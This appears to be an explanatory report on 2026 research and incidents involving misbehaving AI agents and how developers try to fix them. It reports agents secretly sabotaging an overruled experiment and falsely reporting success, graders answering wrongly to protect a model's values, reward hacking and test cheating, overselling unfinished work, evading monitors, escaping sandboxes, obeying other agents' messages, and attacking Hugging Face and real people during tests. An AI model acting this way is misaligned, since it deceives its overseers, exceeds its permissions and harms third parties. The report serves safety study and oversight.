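The fix for blackmail did not make models reliable in other situations. In 2026, Lynch and colleagues looked for new failures by having an AI auditor play the people and systems around each agent. They found four kinds, all in simulations. One was helping a user commit fraud, which is mostly misuse. GPT-5.5 sometimes warned the investors instead, from the user's laptop and without permission.

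The most serious failure was secret sabotage. In one scenario, an agent at an AI company objected to an experiment on another model, and the team overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, acting as the agent, interfered anyway in 19 of 20 runs, secretly in 11 of them. In one run, it replaced the experiment's data so that the procedure would do nothing, then reported that the job had finished successfully. It admitted this only when the project lead asked specific questions.

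Kimi K2.6 acted secretly once. The other ten models never did in 200 runs, but many of them interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6 blocked or altered the experiment in 13 of its 20 runs, Sonnet 4.6 in 11 and GPT-5.5 in 7, each time telling the team. Open interference is much better than sabotage because people can reverse a change they know about, but it still exceeds the agent's permissions.

Another experiment bears on how far developers can trust their own repairs. Models now grade and monitor other models, so Lynch and colleagues had several grade 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an instruction on ethical grounds. The task was to determine whether Claude had followed its operator's instructions, and the correct answer was always no.

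When the graders read that a "no" would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong answer 85.6% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 74.4%. When they read that a "yes" would have that effect, the rates on the same transcripts were 16.7% and 3.3%. A stricter definition of compliance brought Mythos Preview's rate down to 6.7%, largely because it often declined to answer. Graders from other developers made far fewer of these errors, but the comparison isn't fair because the researchers had chosen transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend.

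In the last scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 worked for a fictional Anthropic team and found evidence that the company had overstated a safety result. It raised the matter internally, but leadership told it to stop. When it tried to email outside auditors, the system blocked the message. It then gave the evidence to a hesitant employee and helped her word a post for researchers at other companies. The models rarely leaked the evidence directly. Opus 4.7 did so in 3 of 20 runs, and no other model did so more than once.

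The rates in these scenarios are rough. The researchers searched for failures and adjusted the scenarios against particular models, so a low score may mean only that nobody found a version that would make that model fail. A model with no failures in 20 runs could still have a true failure rate of up to about 16%, by the statistical interval Lynch and colleagues use. Showing with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.4% would take about 750 runs with no failures.

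The agents of 2025 mostly blackmailed people to protect themselves or an assigned goal, but many of the 2026 agents broke the rules for reasons that a decent person might share, such as exposing a false safety claim. Teaching a model to reason about ethics may also make it more willing to act on its conclusions, which could explain the change, though these experiments do not test this. By Anthropic's own standard, this behaviour is still a failure, because Claude's constitution tells it to raise concerns or decline to continue instead of taking drastic action. It is also a problem for customers, because the agent overrides their instructions whatever its motive.

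### Whether a fix survives more training

After developers improve a model's behaviour, they usually keep training it to be better at coding, mathematics and long tasks, and this can undo the improvement. In the OpenAI and Apollo study, covert acts became more common again when the researchers gave a safety-trained model further training for performance alone. The researchers also gave one model a hidden goal of sabotaging a hypothetical GPT-5. Safety training suppressed the goal, but hostile prompts could bring it back.

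One response is to shape a model's behaviour before the later stages of training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a test of this idea on a model similar to o4-mini. Midtraining comes between pretraining, when a model learns from a huge collection of text, and the later training that turns it into a useful assistant. OpenAI gave one copy of the model 230,000 documents about AIs that choose to behave well, and another copy the same number about AIs that choose to behave badly. A third copy skipped midtraining. All three then received the same training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training.

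On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. On most of the chat tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed good or bad behaviour, and on one benchmark the copy with the bad examples behaved better. On tests of agents, which included secret rule-breaking and coding problems that a model could pass only by cheating, the three average scores did not differ significantly. Scores on science questions and programming contests did not differ significantly either, so the method did not measurably reduce capability.

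Anthropic had more success training models on documents. Kutasov and colleagues used texts about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably, and with a large set of these the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a separate test on a smaller model, the benefits of the constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

The two results may be compatible. Anthropic's later training rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded only correct answers. Anthropic's documents also described the character of one particular assistant, while OpenAI's were mostly about AIs in general. The experiments don't show which of these differences explains the different results. OpenAI also found that behaviour improved on nearly all its chat tests during RL, so training for performance doesn't always make behaviour worse. But a developer can't assume that a fix will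 last, so it has to test the model again after each stage of training, which takes time that a company racing its competitors may not want to spend.

### Stopping cheating from spreading

Reward hacking is harder to train out than blackmail because training itself may reward it. Learning it can also lead to other misconduct. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic study of November 2025 in which researchers gave a pretrained model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming environments. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had trained it to. It considered harmful goals, cooperated with imaginary criminals and pretended to be well behaved. When the researchers asked it to help write code for the safety study, it produced a deliberately weak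 tool for detecting misconduct.

Anthropic then tried to repair the model with ordinary safety training, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. Afterwards the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved in programming work, which is one of the main jobs that companies give to agents. A developer that tested only conversations would have missed the problem. Penalising the visible signs of misbehaviour can also teach a model to conceal it.

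Inoculation prompting worked better. In this technique, the developer adds an instruction during training that tells the model that cheating is acceptable in this setting. The model still learns to cheat, but in theory, because it has permission, it doesn't also learn that it is the sort of system that breaks rules. In Anthropic's experiment, permission to cheat greatly reduced the wider misconduct, while strict warnings against cheating made it worse, presumably because a model that cheats despite a warning also learns to disobey. Anthropic uses the technique in training Claude, as a backstop for cheating that the company fails to detect.

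Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the effect on an open model, Llama 3.3 70B. They altered the tests for 103 programming problems so that correct solutions would fail. After a short period of RL, the models that had learned to cheat did so nearly every time. On a score that averages ten measures of misconduct, these models scored between 0.25 and 0.36 without inoculation, but with it they scored about the same as models that had never learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny also cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues that found no measurable benefit on the models it tested. The method works in some settings, but researchers can't yet predict which ones.

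Jose and Stastny's main experiment was less encouraging. They tried to give permission before RL rather than during it, using about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way to find flaws. This succeeded by every measure of belief they used. The model spoke well of reward hacking and defended that view when challenged. Yet after the same RL it scored between 0.37 and 0.55, worse than models that had received no treatment. A developer that had relied on asking the model about its views would have expected it to do better than the untreated models.

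Inoculation also does not stop the cheating itself, so a customer would still receive code that only appears to work. To stop the cheating, the developer has to correct the tasks and graders, as Alibaba's Qwen team did and as OpenAI has tried to do in its training since July 2026. Inoculation is useful for any cheating that these corrections miss. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks the available methods have not been enough in practice.

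Anthropic's *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, published in August 2026, shows what could happen if many hackable environments got into training. Researchers deliberately trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's environments that they knew to be hackable. In simulations, the model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks, tampered with its reward and tried to evade monitoring, but it behaved well in tests that had no obvious grader. Developers therefore need tests that offer the model an apparent reward, because a model like this could pass all the others.

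### Letting AI agents look for the fix

Developing and checking a fix takes skilled people a lot of time, so handing the work to AI is appealing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents tried to reduce ten failures, including deception, reward hacking and prompt injection, in small open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tested it and shared the results. Each attempt could use one graphics processor for about half an hour.

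The researchers scored an attempt by how much of the remaining problem it removed:

share closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (1 − score before)

A model whose safety score rises from 0.6 to 0.8 has closed half the gap to a perfect score of 1. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method's overall score was the geometric mean of the shares of the gap it closed on each. Because a geometric mean multiplies the shares together, a method that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero. This discourages the narrow fix that worried Kutasov and colleagues. The researchers also rejected any method that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

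For all ten failures, the leading method improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains also carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger, and almost all held up when an AI auditor probed the models in conversation. Agents that worked on only one benchmark did not find a fix that generalised, which is further evidence that training can easily improve a test score without fixing the underlying behaviour.

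The agents also beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on the seven failures that the researchers had chosen to address. The comparison favoured the agents because the researchers submitted ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could revise theirs, and the agents' winning score was the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance.

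An early test on a commercial model is more relevant to what developers can do. Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an unfinished version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some, but not most, of its alignment training. In about 60 hours and with only 2,400 examples, it reached 65% on an audit of the ten failures. The released Opus 4.8, with Anthropic's full training, scored 72%.

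If results like this hold up, a developer will find it hard to claim that it lacks the time or technique to reduce a failure it can already measure. However, Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive RL on other tasks. Their capability tests for the small models also wouldn't show whether a model had started giving up sooner on difficult jobs, probably the first loss that customers of agents would notice. And a failure that appears only after days of work is much harder to study in half-hour experiments.

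Automated alignment research can also go wrong without anyone cheating. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that much of the work is hard to check, so agents could produce convincing results with serious errors that neither they nor their supervisors notice. The developer would then release a misaligned model, believing the problem was fixed. Chen and colleagues reduced this danger by choosing failures that already had good benchmarks. A developer has no such benchmark for a kind of misconduct it first learns about from an incident.

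## What is seen when agents do real work

Experiments can show that a developer is able to make one behaviour rarer, but not whether each new generation of agents behaves better at work. Well-informed people disagree about that. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, who thinks recent frontier models have far higher rates of misalignment than earlier ones and are more inclined to cheat, lie and scheme. But Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far, by a significant margin, on nearly everything it could measure.

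No public data tracks ordinary use across several generations of models, so nobody outside the companies can check either claim directly. The nearest substitutes are a few audits of real sessions and tests that one evaluator has run on several models.

### Whether newer models cheat more

Rogero collects studies that compare weaker models with stronger ones, and the results are mixed. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that more capable models generally hack more, except for OpenAI's GPT models. ImpossibleBench, which uses coding tasks that nobody can pass honestly, also found more hacking by stronger models, except for Claude. SpecBench, which tests agents on long coding jobs, found that stronger models hacked less.

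Some of this disagreement may be simple arithmetic. An agent has little reason to cheat on a task it can do, so roughly

share of attempts with cheating = share where the agent gets stuck × share of those where it then cheats

Suppose an older model gets stuck on 40% of a test's tasks and cheats on a quarter of those, so it cheats on 10% of tasks overall. Its successor gets stuck on 10% and cheats on half of those, or 5% overall. The measured rate has halved, although the new model is twice as likely to cheat when stuck. On harder tasks, where it got stuck 40% of the time, it would cheat in 20% of attempts. One of the studies Rogero cites, by Kunvar Thaman, is consistent with this. It found that models that didn't hack on standard tasks sometimes did on harder versions.

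Customers tend to give better agents harder jobs, so a fixed test will probably make the newer model look better behaved than it is in real use. Impossible tasks avoid this problem because every model gets stuck every time. A Redwood Research post reports that Mythos Preview hacked about 20% of the time on such tasks despite a clear instruction not to, a rate similar to that of earlier models. This is probably the cleanest comparison between generations of Claude, and it shows no progress. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the post, finds the result somewhat alarming because he guesses that Anthropic has been trying to lower that rate.

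Asking an agent not to cheat has generally worked poorly. Rogero reproduces METR's 2025 results for a task on which the model hacked in 80% of attempts. The rate was 70% when the prompt asked it not to reward hack, and 95% when the prompt asked it to use only methods the task's designer probably intended.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one test on five models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model had to hack its way to a hidden string of characters in a simulated environment, within stated limits. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* counts an attempt as cheating if the model goes outside those limits, for instance by searching the internet for the solution or attacking the machine it is running on. All five models cheated in some attempts. GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of attempts, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's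 safety institute tried to cheat*. Mythos Preview cheated in 7.8%, according to ThreatCluster's *AI Models Caught Cheating in Cybersecurity Evaluations* (2026), a news aggregator's summary.

AISI found no clear relationship between cheating and a model's capability. It infers that the details of how a developer trains a model substantially affect cheating. That is mildly encouraging because developers control training, but they may not know which details to change.

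These rates are minimums, because the AI monitor that searched the records for cheating may have missed some. Asking the models would have worked less well, since they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. The attempt set off a security alert.

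### A model that METR could not measure

Cheating also makes tests of a model's abilities less reliable. METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a person, that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

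METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and detected cheating at a higher rate than in any public model it had tested with the same agent setup. On one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would score it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR's estimate for Sol depends almost entirely on how it scores cheating attempts.

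| How METR scores a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The range is so wide because the estimate depends on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 20 hours. It solves two honestly, cheats on six and fails two. If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 20% and the model's horizon is shorter than 20 hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80% and the horizon is longer. If the evaluator discards the six cheating attempts, the model has solved two out of four and its horizon is 20 hours, though four attempts are very little evidence. Discarding Sol's cheating attempts left METR with no data for several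 of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't consider any of its three estimates for Sol robust.

The scoring rule mattered much less for GPT-5.4, an earlier OpenAI model. Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* reports 5.7 hours under the usual rule and 13 hours with cheating allowed. The article is AI-generated, so its numbers may be unreliable. If they are right, the ratio between the two scores grew from about 2 for GPT-5.4 to more than 20 for the later model. The cheating rate may have grown much less, because a few extra successes on the longest tasks can change the estimate a lot.

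METR gave no percentage for Sol. In 2025 it had found that o3 tried to reward hack in 1% to 2% of its attempts on two sets of tasks, according to *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs*. Cheating by OpenAI's models in METR's tests has therefore probably increased, but nobody can tell from these figures by how much. METR says the prompt and the exact wording of a task can affect the rate. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, although METR states that the review didn't change its conclusions.

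METR found the result somewhat reassuring. Sol cheated openly, and OpenAI's monitoring of internal use also caught it misbehaving, so METR thinks the company would probably notice something worse. METR would be more worried if a later model misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. On this view, a falling rate of misbehaviour would not by itself show that behaviour had improved.

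### Attacks on real people during a test

Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents that AISI was testing on a hacking challenge targeted real people and organisations. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, spread across 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that the target relies on. It opened a GitHub account, made up online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept the code.

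According to AISI's technical paper, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, the attempts failed, AISI knows of no real-world harm, and it is uncertain how far the model recognised that its targets were real. AISI published its findings on 4 August, and a second testing firm disclosed similar incidents the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

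The seven models AISI tested took unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, but the rate varied widely between them. Five took no such action. If AISI had divided the runs evenly among the models, Mythos 5 would have taken unsanctioned action in about half of its runs.

Neither figure is an estimate for ordinary use. The task was hacking, so an agent that attacked something was already doing most of what it had been told to do. The conditions were also deliberately permissive, with internet access and cyber misuse filters turned off (Lagonsin, 2026, *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions*). A customer who asks an agent to tidy a spreadsheet doesn't give it a reason to attack anyone or the freedom to do so. The runs are better evidence of what a capable agent does with a difficult goal, open access and no filter, which is roughly the position of some agents inside AI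 companies.

### What the repeated tests add up to

The table lists the measures that evaluators have repeated, or nearly repeated, on more than one model. It includes two of Anthropic's tests from earlier sections.

| Test | Models and rates | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmail scenario (Anthropic) | Claude Sonnet 4: 79%. Sonnet 4.5: 0%, or about 7% with its awareness of the test suppressed | Down |
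| Siren sandbox test (Anthropic) | Mythos 5: 25.8%. Mythos 5.1: 12.7%. Newest models: 0.6–1.6% | Down |
| Hacking on impossible tasks (Redwood Research) | Earlier models: similar. Mythos Preview: about 20% | Flat |
| Cheating on hacking challenges (AISI) | Five models, including GPT-5.4 at 14.1% and Mythos Preview at 7.8% | No clear trend with capability |
| Cheating on software tasks (METR) | o3: 1–2%. GPT-5.6 Sol: the highest of any public model, with no percentage | Up, on different sets of tasks |

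Both falling rates come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, while the rising rate comes from an outsider's test of OpenAI's models. Since both the company and the tester differ, the table can't show which one explains the difference. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did very well on Gray Swan's outside test of reward hacking, but a single score can't establish a trend.

Newer agents work for longer than the previous generation, which gives them more chances to go wrong even if their tendencies haven't changed. Detection also improves between generations. If the true rate of harmful behaviour falls from 10% to 6% while the share that monitoring catches rises from 50% to 90%, the reported rate rises from 5% to 5.4%. A company that invests in monitoring can therefore appear worse than one that doesn't monitor its agents.

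Evaluators also replace tests that models have mastered or learned to recognise, so older and newer results are not directly comparable. Developers choose which results go into their system cards and work to improve the numbers they publish. Greenblatt suspects that Anthropic has fitted its models too closely to its own measures. He took its descriptions of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 to mean that the models were very well aligned, but found them a good deal worse in practice.

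### Agents that oversell their work

Transluce, a research organisation, examined real coding sessions instead of tests. Rogero reports that it found high rates of agents falsely claiming success ("overselling") and weakening the processes meant to monitor or review them. Nearly 2% of the transcripts contained a flagrant or highly consequential case. The findings cover a single period, so they can't show a trend, but they show that the problem exists outside evaluations.

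Stuart Russell of Berkeley described an example to Fortune. A user asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to go through 80 files and fix what it could. It reported that all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11 of them.

Greenblatt's post for Redwood Research, published in April 2026, is the most detailed single-user account of such behaviour. He asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to a different way of running tasks. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions, but left the program using the old ones and did no testing. The existing tests passed because the code they checked hadn't changed. In its summary, the model described this as an "additive approach" that preserved the old versions. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it answered that it had not.

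Other cases follow the same pattern. An agent ran a script to set up new computers and saw error messages, but reported that the job was finished. Another merged several solutions to a problem without pointing out that one had got its good score through blatant cheating, though it said so immediately when asked.

Greenblatt tried a checklist that the agent had to complete before stopping. The agent skipped steps and cited time constraints that didn't exist. He then blocked it from stopping until it said it had completed the whole list, and it sometimes said so falsely. Separate AI reviewers helped, but the agent's confident write-ups often fooled them. He estimated that measures tailored to the problem resolved about 80% of one aspect and 50% of another. They also made the work slower and the results more bloated.

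He thinks this happens mainly because training on hard-to-check tasks rewards agents for making their work look successful, and they carry the habit into real use. Suppose an agent has to write a research report and the grader can only skim it. Out of eight attempts, two finish the work, three leave something out and admit it, and three leave something out but present the report as complete. The grader gives 1 to the five that look complete and 0 to the three candid ones. Under the training formula described at the start, each complete-looking report gets a push of about +0.77 and each candid one about −1.29. Training therefore reinforces overselling as strongly as finishing the job, even though overselling takes less work, and it discourages admitting that something was left out.

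Some evidence fits this. The parts that Opus 4.5 skipped were typically the harder ones, where failure was likely and a program couldn't easily check the result. Rogero also cites an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which o3 learned that its grader rewarded something different from what its users wanted. The model strongly favoured the grader, and more so as training went on.

Greenblatt suspects the agents' behaviour comes from a mix of learned habits and motivated reasoning rather than a hidden plan, and he concedes that some of the failures may be plain incompetence. He expects people who closely supervise an agent on routine programming to see much less of this behaviour than he does.

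### A reply from inside a laboratory

An employee of an AI company, who sometimes describes current models as "pretty aligned", replied in the comments on the Redwood Research post. The employee accepted that agents make only a superficial effort on tasks that are hard to evaluate and misrepresent how much they have done, but objected that people had feared much worse from models this capable. In the employee's view, current models don't persistently pursue harmful goals, scheme against their overseers or strategically cover up mistakes. The employee considers the remaining problems less adversarial and easier to detect, and thinks they mostly make the agents less useful.

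Greenblatt agreed with much of this, but was less sure about some OpenAI models, which he thinks do reason about how to please a grader. The two almost entirely agree on whether agents oversell their work, and differ mainly over how reassuring the absence of scheming is.

The employee also admitted having thought these behaviours were somewhat rarer than they now seemed, because Greenblatt's way of working brings them out more than most uses the employee had seen. This weakens the argument that developers will notice faults because they use their own agents, since staff can use a model every day and still miss how it behaves when others use it.

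More important for the question of ability, Greenblatt conceded that he had been wrong to expect companies not to release models that obviously reward hack. He had thought the behaviour would be easy to train away. People at AI companies tell him that such faults usually have mundane causes, which suggests that a developer could often find and remove them. But he has also come to think that the companies are less competent than he had assumed, and that their training is a complicated mess that is hard to intervene in. Such a company could be willing to fix a fault, know of methods that work in experiments, and still release the next model with it.

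### When customers complain

In the same month, Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, published an audit of nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions. Nolan reports that she concluded the tool had become "lazy", breaking off its reasoning early, avoiding responsibility and taking the easiest route instead of the best one. Anthropic later blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise that inadvertently made it do less.

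Aditya Singhal, who works on agents at Amazon, describes how this can happen. People who grade answers during training tend to prefer long ones, so models learn to write them. Long answers cost more to produce, so developers try to shorten them, and if they go too far, the model quietly does less than the user asked. On this account, the fault was a side effect of saving money. Anthropic had a commercial reason to make the change, and customer complaints then gave it one to deal with the result.

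The audit also shows that it can take a lot of evidence to establish a fault, even one that customers notice. A user with a dozen disappointing sessions might have blamed the task or the prompt. Few customers have thousands of sessions to examine, or a director with time to examine them.

### Whether visible faults go first

If the market argument is right, developers will fix faults that customers notice before faults that customers miss. Greenblatt's comparison of two Claude models gives this some support. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5, and customers eventually notice unfinished tasks. But he saw much more cheating from Opus 4.6, in well over half of attempts on some kinds of work. Most other problems seemed about the same in both models.

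Two changes weaken the comparison. Greenblatt attributes most of the improvement to growth in the context window, the amount of text a model can work with at once, from 200,000 tokens (fragments of words) to a million. The older model tended to quit as it approached the limit, and the newer one rarely got near it. He had also moved to harder tasks at about the same time, which may account for much of the extra cheating.

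He assumed the same pattern in his forecasts. In April 2026 he gave about a 70% chance that the problems he described would be greatly reduced on comparable work within a year, and about a 45% chance that they would almost disappear. He thought similar problems would very likely persist on tasks so hard to check that experts often disagree about the answer. It is too early to judge these forecasts.

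Other evidence fits the prediction badly. Few faults are more visible than deleted files, yet after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, several developers complained that it had deleted files. OpenAI acknowledged the problem and promised a fix. Customers' anger may speed up a repair, but it didn't keep the fault out of a new model. The sharp fall on Anthropic's Siren test also fits badly, because it concerns agents leaving their sandboxes, which mostly threatens outsiders. Publicity about the summer's attacks may explain the fall, but ordinary customer complaints probably don't.

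The prediction is also hard to test fairly, because a fault that nobody has found looks the same as one that a developer has fixed. Hidden faults are documented only when somebody like Greenblatt or AISI looks for them.

Whether training rewards a behaviour may matter as much as whether customers see it. Ordinary training doesn't reward blackmail, and blackmail almost disappeared from Anthropic's tests once the company trained against it. Cheating and overselling can get a high score whenever they fool the grader, so each new round of training can bring them back. This would explain why the rate on impossible tasks stayed near 20%, although Anthropic could measure it and had strong commercial reasons to reduce it.

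## How OpenAI responded to its agent incidents in 2026

OpenAI, too, could measure its agents' cheating, and after July 2026 it had an unusually strong reason to act, because the cheating had led to an attack on another company. Its response therefore tests both its ability and its willingness to stop harmful behaviour. Nearly all of the incidents arose in training, testing or internal use, so they show how well OpenAI controls its own agents but are only indirect evidence about the agents its customers use.

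### The breach of Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It used ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string of characters. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes without internet access and expected them to work separately. Instead, the agents used an internal software store as a message board, got onto the internet and searched for answers. They guessed that Hugging Face might host some, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into its systems. They ran code on 41 of its production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to OpenAI's technical report.

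The attack couldn't have raised the agents' scores. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents already had the right string, which they had worked out by cheating. They carried on because they had read online that the grader would also check how they got the string, but OpenAI's version of the grader didn't check this.

Some agents refused to take part. One read the message board, described the activity in its reasoning as clearly unethical and did not join in. Others argued against particular steps, such as emailing the owner of a dataset to ask for access. But a message from another agent could be enough to overcome this restraint. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

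OpenAI was slow to realise what had happened. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July over suspicious activity in its internal network. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI found out that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI (2026) announced its involvement on 21 July.

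### What OpenAI thinks went wrong

OpenAI blames part of the behaviour on its own training, which had rewarded the shortcuts and break-ins described earlier. Training also affected how agents communicated. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between them stayed roughly level, which hid a sharp rise in serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents.

OpenAI believes the messaging grew out of a skill it deliberately taught. It trains models to hand parts of a job to other agents and message them through an official tool. In rare cases, agents without the tool improvised their own channels, and training reinforced that too. Dropping this training might reduce the unauthorised messages, but it would also make agents worse at the large jobs customers want them for.

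Persistence was another cause. The test had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the others. Agents also used the board more when OpenAI let them reason for longer, and it let some of them reason far longer than its products allow. Since an agent that can't solve a task tends to keep working on it, these figures don't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of time.

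OpenAI had also run the tests without its production safeguards. To measure the models' full ability, it turned off the filters that block hacking requests. It also left out the production system prompt, the second model that reviews risky actions, and the monitor that reads a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct.

A monitor can watch an agent without changing what it does, so the wish to measure full ability doesn't explain why the test had no monitor. OpenAI already ran such monitors on many of its large training runs and on most internal coding, but it hadn't extended them to this test, which rewarded breaking into software. Monitoring uses a lot of computing power, which may be one reason, but OpenAI doesn't give one.

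Finally, staff saw warning signs but didn't act on them effectively. In late May, one team noticed an agent using the message board and agents reaching the internet. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and the improvised message board but advised that the test didn't need to stop. By 5 July the agents had knocked the software store offline, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. They rebuilt it and blocked the known weaknesses, and the tests restarted on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders handling the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand what it meant, although some of their colleagues had known about it for more than a week.

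This account is candid, but parts of it are hard to check. OpenAI compared behaviour across records of past training but didn't train a second copy of the model without the faulty rewards, so it can't say how much of the behaviour those rewards caused. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI limited METR and Redwood Research to one week in July, so their 91-page analysis offers little independent evidence about the earlier training or the missed warnings. The analysis does include a statement from METR that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions.

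### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's repairs cover each of these causes. Some try to change the model's tendencies and others only contain them.

| What went wrong | OpenAI's repair | What the repair does |
|---|---|---|
| Training rewarded shortcuts and break-ins | Graders that judge how an agent did the task as well as whether it finished | Tries to remove the tendency |
| Agents kept going on impossible tasks | Rewards for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely | Tries to remove the tendency |
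| Agents obeyed messages from strangers | Training tasks that teach models to distrust unauthorised instructions | Tries to remove the tendency |
| Agents found ways out of the sandbox | Stronger isolation, tighter limits on internet access, and attacks on the sandbox by OpenAI's own models | Contains the behaviour |
| Nobody monitored the tests | Monitoring for all training and tests with tools, for models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol or more so | Contains the behaviour |
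| Staff saw the signs and let the tests run | Automatic alerts, and clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop or restart a run | Contains the behaviour |

The reward for stopping safely could make a large difference on impossible tasks. Suppose a model attempts an impossible task eight times. It breaks into another system to get the answer once, reports that the task is broken three times, and fails four times. Under the old grader, only the break-in scores, and it gets a push of about +2.65 by the formula given earlier. If the new grader detects the break-in and gives 1 to each honest report, each report gets a push of about +1.29 and the break-in gets about −0.77, so training discourages the break-in. If the grader misses the break-in and gives it 1 as well, all four get +1, and training reinforces the break-in as strongly as the honest reports.

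Grading also requires knowing which tasks are impossible. OpenAI lists impossible tasks among the causes of the incident, but its evidence is that no model had ever solved them, and a task may be possible even if no model has solved it yet. If OpenAI rewards agents for giving up on tasks that are only hard, the agents may learn to give up too early, and customers would quickly notice.

OpenAI's new rule for stopping a run might have changed the outcome in June. When the most severe alerts go off, staff must now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. On 27 June the alarm was real and staff knew its cause, but they judged that the test could continue. The new rule would have required them to pause it if OpenAI had classed the alert as severe enough. The company is also working on a system that ends a test automatically when nobody responds.

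These repairs are evidence about OpenAI's incentives as well as its ability. OpenAI acknowledges that many of the alignment methods were in development well before the incident and that it is now applying them more broadly. The breach therefore seems to have changed the company's priorities at least as much as its knowledge. Other repairs required new work, and OpenAI reports that the effort delayed its frontier research at significant cost.

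The company also claims that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is probably true, but OpenAI studied the incident and then improved the monitor's ability to detect this kind of behaviour. The claim is therefore good evidence that OpenAI can catch a repeat of the July incident, but weaker evidence that it would catch something unfamiliar. An alert would also have helped only if staff had acted on it.

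### Why a hundredfold drop is not a cure

In its investigation after the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure outside the scope of an ExploitGym task. It ran the test with a short, generic system prompt of the kind it uses for research models, and again with the production system prompt and harness (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work). The production safeguards could reduce the rate more than 100-fold.

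This is good news for customers, because they normally get the production version. It also suggests that OpenAI could have prevented much of the damage in July with measures it already had. However, OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary in its technical report. It credits the ChatGPT harness in one passage and the harness for Codex, its coding agent, in another. It also doesn't give the original rate or the number of runs.

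The drop reflects containment more than cure, because the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, were the same in both conditions. The production prompt encouraged the model to stay within bounds, and when OpenAI removed it, the old behaviour came back. A developer can keep such a prompt in place in ordinary use, but researchers often need to run models without it. The July agents were running without it when they broke into Hugging Face.

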